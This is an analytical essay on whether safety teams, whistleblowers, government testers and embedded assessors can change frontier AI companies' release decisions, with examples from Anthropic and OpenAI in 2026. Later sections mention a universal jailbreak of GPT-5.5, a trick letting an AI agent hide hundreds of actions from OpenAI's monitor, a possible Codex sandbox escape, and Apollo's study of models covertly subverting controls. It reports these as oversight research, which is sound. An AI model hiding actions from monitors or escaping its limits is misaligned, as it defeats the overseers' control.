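| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, clearly has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
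| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Version 3.0 contains no promise to delay in that case.

Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to take on such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also pointed to ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and future safeguards that no company could build alone. It cited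 a RAND report's conclusion that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is currently impossible.

As GovAI explains, Anthropic's old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching it would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. A team under that pressure may choose easier tests or interpret a borderline result generously, and then the strict rule never applies.

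Anthropic's models were already approaching one threshold, which covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one for AI research. The timing looks bad, but the dates alone don't show that Anthropic removed the threshold because a model was about to reach it, since a complete rewrite of such a policy probably takes months. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, though it had concluded that the old rule didn't require one.

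GovAI researchers worried that dropping the pledge to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have drawn scrutiny, perhaps from regulators, whereas publishing a report that acknowledged high risk and defending the launch anyway would draw less. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They argued that if Anthropic believed companies couldn't solve the problem alone, it should have been pushing harder for regulation.

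On balance, though, they came to view the new version more favourably than they had at first. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. They preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

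If leadership would have kept the old promise, safety staff lost influence, because a test result could have forced a pause. If leadership would have used the escape clause, they lost much less, and they may now find it easier to report a dangerous result because it no longer threatens to halt the company. The delay to pretraining in November 2026 shows that Anthropic can still stop when it wants to, but not that a safety team could make it stop.

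Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic does not treat as binding. The company hoped the roadmap would secure people and money for work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. By 2 April 2026 it had met two of the goals. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, which was rather easy because the projects didn't have to succeed. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

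### Separate teams and teams inside research

A safety team's influence also depends on where it sits in the company. A separate team has its own manager, who can take bad news straight to leadership, but researchers may not show the team a model until most of the choices are final. Safety staff who work inside a research team see problems earlier and can fix some of them without asking anyone. But their manager is also responsible for the research team's progress and may not want to pass on every reason to slow down.

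Suppose a separate team discovers 40% of the serious problems with a model and reports all of them to leadership, while staff inside research discover 80% but their manager passes on only half. In both cases leadership hears about 40%. The second arrangement is better if staff fix many of the unreported problems themselves, but worse if only a delay could fix those problems.

OpenAI has moved between these arrangements. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. That September it formed a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, which focused more on communication than on technical research, according to AI CERTs. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reported in February that the company had closed that team too. Achiam became chief futurist and resigned in July, a few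 days before news broke that Heidecke, the head of safety, was leaving, according to Gizmodo.

In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety with research and put its safety staff under Glaese, who reports to Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical newsletter article. Chen told staff in a memo that demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often. Faster releases make early access to a model more useful to safety staff, but they also give a research chief more reason to want short safety reviews.

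The newsletter counted Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed the company's recent personnel changes more to strategy than to the general competition for AI talent. Whatever the reasons, frequent departures can weaken a team, because executives often trust a particular person, and a successor has to earn that trust again. Jain, Heidecke's successor, had already led safety teams at OpenAI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

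OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the merger, so the new structure did not prevent the company from stopping a release. An outsider would learn more from a case where Glaese's research staff wanted to launch and her safety staff objected.

Interviews with people in similar jobs suggest that reorganisations themselves do harm. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed about 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They found three main obstacles: companies put product launches first, ethical problems were hard to express in the metrics that companies used to reward staff, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the interviewees relied on. Raising a concern was therefore often a personal risk.

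Rakova, Yang and colleagues earlier interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). Many described companies where action came mainly in response to outside pressure, accountability was unclear and incentives worked against responsible AI. Neither study used a random sample, and both covered a much wider range of work than tests for catastrophic risks at frontier companies. Still, the complaint about metrics fits the GPT-4o episode well.

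### Computing power and staff

A company can publish a safety policy without giving up much, but to give a safety team computing power and engineers, it has to take them away from other work. The resources a team receives are therefore better evidence of the company's priorities than its promises are, provided outsiders can find out what those resources were.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. AI CERTs describes this as about 20% of the company's total computing power, which would be a much bigger promise if the company kept buying more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and has 1,000 today, the original pledge would be 20 units, while 20% of the current total would be 200.

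The team lasted less than a year after the announcement. When Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that leadership had repeatedly turned down requests for more and that the team's allocation had never come close to the promised 20%. OpenAI arguably still had three years to provide the rest, but it had dissolved the team that was supposed to use it. The pledge brought the company favourable attention in 2023, and outsiders had no regular figures to check it against.

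Anthropic's transfer of well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring in November 2026 is stronger evidence, because staff actually moved and the transfer coincided with a delay in training. But the delay also made the transfer easier, since some of those people had less training work to do. Keeping them in their new roles will be harder when pretraining starts again in January and other managers want their engineers back. The number of people transferred is also weak evidence of authority, since engineers who build monitoring tools can make a model safer without having any say in when the company releases it.

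Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer formally has some influence over resources, because the job includes overseeing whether the policy gets enough of them. GovAI suggested that the company also commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. A fixed number of people would be easy to check, but it would become a smaller share of the company as it grew. A percentage would keep pace with growth, though the company could meet it by relabelling ordinary engineering as safety work. To judge either commitment, an outsider would need to know what the staff worked on and how much computing power they could use.

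## Dissent, resignation and protection for staff who speak out

Safety staff who lose an argument with leadership can keep arguing, leave or put up with the decision. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving an organisation, which he called exit, with trying to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people more likely to try voice first, even when leaving would be easy.

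An employee of an AI company can voice dissent internally, to a manager or the board. She can also make a protected report, which means giving information to someone the law specifically allows her to tell, such as a state attorney general. Or she can warn the public, usually without that protection. Resignation is a form of exit, but people who resign with a public statement also use voice.

### Threatening to leave

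Leadership has the most reason to listen to researchers before they leave. Suppose a group of them wants to delay a launch, which would cost the company $20 million, and replacing them would cost $50 million. On these figures alone, leadership should agree to the delay if it thinks the researchers are more than 40% likely to leave otherwise (20/50). Once they have left, the company has to pay the $50 million anyway, so a delay no longer saves it anything. The threat also has to be believable. If a researcher threatened to resign over each of the last four launches and stayed, leadership won't believe a fifth threat.

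Wiblin, a podcast host, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies give in to criticism partly because they fear their staff will see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. He wants more people to apply such pressure, so he has a motive to believe it works. But in November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and the threat helped bring Altman back without their having to carry it out. Those employees were defending a popular chief executive, though, and a few safety researchers who want to delay one of his products have much less leverage.

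Resignations can also weaken later objections. Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality often leave first. When a public school gets worse, for example, the parents who would have complained loudest may move their children to a private one. If three people on a safety team are willing to object to launches and two resign, leadership can ignore the remaining one more easily than it could have ignored all three.

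Staff who stay can lose influence too. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". A head of safety who objects to every launch risks being discounted in the same way.

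### OpenAI in 2024

By May 2024, eight people known for their concerns about AI safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI reportedly fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence.

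Four of the eight (Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and Cullen O'Keefe) appear not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return. That fits Hirschman's worry, since the company lost several of the people most willing to disagree with their colleagues. The departures made OpenAI's treatment of safety a public issue, but the immediate change inside the company was the closure of the Superalignment team.

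Kokotajlo gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI later. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms. This is good evidence that dissent changed a decision, because the company reversed a written policy soon after former employees and journalists exposed it. However, the policy concerned employment contracts, which a company can change without delaying a model.

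Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's confidentiality agreements violated federal whistleblower protections. AIWI credits the complaint with influencing several bills, but says nobody has disclosed whether the SEC acted on it. Five senators also asked Altman about the agreements, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

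In June 2024, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn". According to The Verge, they wanted AI companies to stop using non-disparagement clauses, set up a verifiably anonymous way to report problems, let staff take concerns to the public, and promise not to retaliate. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy prohibits retaliation, but the company itself interprets the policy. California later wrote anonymous reporting and a ban on retaliation into law, but did not give staff the right to go public.

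### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. All three had worked on preserving people's ability to monitor what AI models are doing. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers can read it to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. Balesni and Korbak co-led a 2025 paper, which Wang co-authored, arguing that companies should preserve this ability to monitor models.

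*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, is the main source for the events before the dismissals. In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about this second proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

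Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He raised concerns internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, who oversees safety and research, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, so Korbak talked to him too, on OpenAI's Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

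On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its security staff questioned several employees, including the three researchers, and asked to see their personal phones. According to Balesni, the security staff also named Greenblatt as the suspected source. Some of the researchers had set their chats with him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

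Each of them reports a different reason for the dismissal, and they say OpenAI never explained in writing what information they had mishandled.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Too much contact with outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt |
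| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal |

Wang says she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. She said that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

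On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups. They also wanted clear rules on what work with such groups was allowed, thezvi notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

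OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but it didn't explain what the further breach was. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter about monitoring.

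Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. Outsiders can't check this without the investigation's findings, the information policy in force at the time and the executives' reasons for the decision. Some of the Signal messages may no longer exist. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to discuss its former employees, as thezvi acknowledges.

Wiblin thinks the three different reasons, given at the same hour, suggest a pretext. But a single leak investigation could also turn up different violations and end in simultaneous dismissals. OpenAI's earlier tolerance of criticism is some evidence for its side. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The researchers' account would be much more convincing if it turned out that some of the other employees whom security questioned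 had used disappearing messages with outsiders but had never criticised the company, and kept their jobs.

Whichever account is true, the dismissals can discourage other staff from speaking out, because employees don't know what the three were fired for. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He isn't a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what information the three had shared and why sharing it was a reason to fire them. They also asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

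### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining rather than on a safety team. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

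Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried about what companies would do as the pressure to win increased. Because his warning was a judgment about the whole race, outsiders can't verify it the way they could verify a claim that a company skipped a particular test.

International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed. Staying may do more good than resigning if Anthropic listens to people like Hubinger, but his presence also makes it easier for the company to say it takes the danger seriously.

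The size of the audience raises the question of whether Coxon had help with publicity. He wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He is therefore unlikely to have been trying to raise the company's value. A campaign group or publicist may still have helped to promote the post or arrange his interviews. Such help wouldn't make his claims less true, but the number of views would then partly reflect the helper's contacts.

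Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the industry to pace its development and Altman agreed. Coxon may have influenced them, but the timing is weak evidence because they were also under other pressure. METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack in August, and many AI company employees, including Wang, had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. If a draft of Amodei's essay from before 8 September exists, it would suggest that Coxon affected the essay's timing at most.

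### Whom the law protects

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has given special whistleblower protection to AI company employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model that escapes control and injures someone. All three researchers OpenAI fired might qualify. A pretraining researcher like Coxon probably wouldn't, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government or their superiors.

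SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. They may report this to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

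An employee who sues must first show that a protected report contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. Outsiders can't determine this for OpenAI's dismissals, but a court could demand the documents needed to do so. Korbak and Balesni raised concerns internally, but a general worry that future models will be hard to monitor may not count as a specific and substantial danger.

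In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, former employees, contractors and others who report internally or to a public authority. It also protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an authority fails to act in time or the danger is imminent. The directive takes effect through member states' national laws, so it is unlikely to help someone who works for an American company in San Francisco.

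The main federal whistleblower protections in the United States were not written for AI. They cover employees who report possible securities violations to the SEC and staff of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A researcher could use these laws if her company lied to investors about safety, but probably not if it openly took a terrible risk. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close this gap.

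Suppose a researcher discovers that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous pathogen. She reasonably believes that this poses a catastrophic risk and that her company is breaking AI law. She sends the confidential test data to an outside evaluator without permission.

| Who receives the data | Under SB 53, if she works in California | Under the directive, if she works in the EU |
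|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected |
| A public authority that the law names | Protected | Protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Generally not protected |
| The public | Not protected | Protected only in limited circumstances |

The evaluator may understand the data better than anyone in the attorney general's office, but the company can fire her for consulting that office. If she also reported the result to her manager, she could argue that the company was really punishing her for that report. A contract with the company helps her only as far as it allows the exchange, and the company can say that she went beyond what it allowed. OpenAI and Korbak disagree over roughly this point.

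Lawmakers could protect disclosures to approved evaluators, but companies would reasonably worry about their designs being stolen. In the meantime, clear internal rules would reduce the risk to staff. In October 2026, Anthropic told employees they should share information with METR, except for certain categories, such as model architectures, that it considered especially likely to leak.

### Whether warnings changed decisions about models

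Before the Hugging Face attack, objections inside OpenAI seem to have had little effect on how it tested models. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. After the attack, OpenAI built new monitors and ran them on a replay of the incident. OpenAI said they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead.

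The replay was an easier test than a live attack because OpenAI already knew what had happened. Still, it suggests that the two employees had identified an important gap. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, in which staff know about a problem but leadership acts only after a disaster. The earlier warnings may have made the response faster or better, but showing this would require evidence that the new monitoring used the employees' ideas.

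Staff had complained about OpenAI's security for even longer. The Indian Express article *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* describes concerns that employees raised with leaders and the board, starting before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. That timing makes the attack a more likely trigger than the old complaints, though the complaints may have influenced what the engineers worked on.

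The fired researchers' letter had little obvious effect on OpenAI's plans. Altman had already promised on 12 September to embed outside assessors with employee-level access, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro linked the agreements to political pressure and the White House accord, though the letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to drop the idea. According to thezvi, all three researchers objected that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. The assessors' projects are short and their access is limited, so OpenAI did not meet the part of the researchers' request that would have required it to go further.

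## Government testing offices and outside assessors

The assessors that OpenAI gave access to can't block a release, and neither can the government offices that test AI models in Britain and the United States. They can still change what a company does. If a tester finds a fault before launch, the developer has a chance to fix it. The tester can also tell officials who have power over the company, or publish the result so that customers, journalists and rivals can ask about it.

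In February 2026, Apollo Research examined the alignment risks of a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to provide a formal assessment, according to its *Scheming research*. Anthropic released the model anyway. Readers can tell from a refusal like this that they shouldn't assume Apollo's approval, but they can't tell what was wrong, if anything was.

### One test from access to fix

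The British and American institutes first tested a model together in 2024, when they tried jailbreaks on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jailbreaks are tricks that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. The model gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Earlier research on AI systems had found similar results, so Anthropic may not have learned much from the test.

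The British institute's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a clearer effect. The institute ran it under a voluntary agreement, in which a company gives testers a model before its public release. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign such agreements with both the British and American offices, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Testers may see more than one version of a model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it gave outside testers both early versions of o3, a 2025 model, and the versions it was about to launch.

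The British institute tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills and the safeguards meant to stop users from misusing them. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had then dealt with the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly test this version, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

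The missing retest matters because fixes often fail. If one in five fixes of this kind failed and nobody retested them, one launch in five would go ahead with a vulnerability that the developer believed it had fixed. A tester who checked each fix before launch could report the failures, giving the developer a chance to try again. OpenAI's campaigns reduced this risk, but OpenAI ran them and reported the results itself.

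By OpenAI's account, the institute's finding changed the safeguards. Whether OpenAI would have found the jailbreak without help is less clear. Finding it took only six hours, and OpenAI had other testers working on the same safeguards, so one of them might have found it before launch. If OpenAI's records show that those testers had already finished and missed it, the institute deserves most of the credit.

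### What the developer still decides

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to work with CAISI. The centre had done more than 40 evaluations by then, which is a respectable number for a small office, but it measures activity rather than effect. For example, if those evaluations turned up ten serious faults, and developers fixed eight but would have found six of those eight themselves, the centre would have made a difference to two faults.

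Because access is voluntary, the developer chooses which model and version to hand over, how long before launch to do so, and what to do about the results. If testers get a model a week before launch and find a fault that takes a month to fix, they are asking the company for a three-week delay after it has already booked the launch event. If they had found the fault two months earlier, the company could have fixed it without delaying the launch.

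Some companies want the centre to be stronger. OpenAI called in June for CAISSI to have more money and responsibilities, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. OpenAI may value competent testers. It may also want testing to stay with a civilian office that cannot stop a launch, rather than move to the security officials who were trying to take it over. Its public support is consistent with either motive or both.

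### Who sets the American centre's agenda

CAISSI is formally part of the Commerce Department, but in 2026 the White House had a large say in who ran it and what it published.

Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to a report by The Information that CNA relayed. That month, the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign as the centre's director days after he had started. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, Hindustan Times reported.

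The White House also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out President Trump's executive order on testing. The halt was apparently still in force in November.

Such a halt can be justified, since a detailed public account of how well a model hacks could help criminals choose their tools. But some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. They also complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together. The critics were anonymous and may have been defending their own offices, but their account fits the sequence of events fairly well, since the officials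 who gained a role in managing the centre then limited what it could say.

CAISSI continued to test models and work with other agencies after June. It could still report faults to developers, and its results may have reached powerful officials faster once the White House took an interest. But it lost its influence through the public, because a company that ignores a private finding no longer has to worry that its customers will read about it in a CAISSI report.

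The federal testing framework has the same problem, because CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it as of 10 September. The framework is voluntary, so a company can legally depart from it. If the text is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company has done so or whether a tester asked for something the framework doesn't cover, and a company that follows the framework can't prove it.

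In October the White House planned to move three CAISSI officials into its own offices, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leadership should be closer to decisions on AI, citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The AP's sources said the White House was informally in charge of the centre by November, but that doesn't establish that the three officials had moved.

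If the White House chooses which models the centre tests and who hears the results, it sets the testers' agenda, regardless of formal reporting lines. This could give findings more influence, because they go directly to people who can act on them. It also makes it easier to shelve a finding that embarrasses a favoured company or helps a disliked one. Unless the results were published, outsiders could not tell which was happening.

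### Britain's access to American models

Most of the models the British institute wants to test are American. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until US authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported that the request came from Cairncross's office. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

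A tester that goes second can lose most of its testing time. If a company finishes a model 30 days before launch and the American review takes the first 25 days, the British institute has five left. That would have been enough to find the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but perhaps not to check a fix.

The request reportedly applied to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which came out on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). On the same day, METR, a private American non-profit, published a summary of its own pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5. It had therefore been able to test a model that the White House reportedly wanted to keep from an allied government's testers.

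Anthropic had already withheld another model, Mythos 5.1, from the British institute, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic may have withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House request, because the US government had earlier in the year stopped it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, or for reasons of its own. The dates of the request and of Anthropic's decision would help to settle this.

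The White House seems to have reversed its request quickly. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). That month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name the others. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also quotes his warning that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Although the institute is much better funded than CAISSI and has a strong reputation, a request from a foreign official was enough to put its access in doubt.

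### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access to unpublished models, data or staff. Such an assessor can look into how a model behaved in training and what employees have used it for since then, which a test just before release can't show.

OpenAI tried this with two researchers, one each from METR and Redwood Research, between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They attacked the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents and found a trick that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to escape its security limits and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but the researchers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring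 system in pilot review*. With GPT-5.5, too, outsiders found the problem and the assurance that it was fixed came from OpenAI.

OpenAI's four November agreements, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had pledged. The table compares them with Anthropic's arrangements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
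|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, activity logs and monitoring records from that run | Report to come |
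| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; selected models, test results and safety case documents; approved staff | Findings, except those on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Researchers at OpenAI using Goodfire's own analysis tools | Some lessons; most findings are for OpenAI's researchers |
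| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Its findings without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a Risk Report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Model behaviour, attacks on models and safeguards | More limited than METR's so far | Less than METR so far |

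Apollo's project comes closest to testing a safety case. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that models don't try to subvert them even in demanding tests, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. If Apollo rejects one of these claims, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that a similar model is safe. But Apollo may look only at models, periods and questions that it has agreed on with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). If the agreed period were March, for example, a clean result on internal use would be little evidence about April.

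The rules on conversations are stricter still. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to terms that thezvi quotes. Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an engineer whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

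Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). This is a serious gap because an assessor who could search Slack might find a warning like the one two employees reportedly gave before the Hugging Face attack, while an assessor without access would have to know which employee to ask. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to more staff.

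METR wanted to do a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI, but OpenAI limited it to one training run. METR can decide what to look for within that run and how. The two have also agreed in principle to a second review, of OpenAI's monitoring, but haven't yet agreed on what it should cover. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what it covers. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms of METR's work support the criticism.

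thezvi called the projects good news and a retreat from Altman's pledge at the same time, which seems fair. None of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The nearest is a second project that OpenAI and Transluce hope to begin in early 2027, for about eight weeks, with information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would give an outsider a rare look at whether safety findings change launches.

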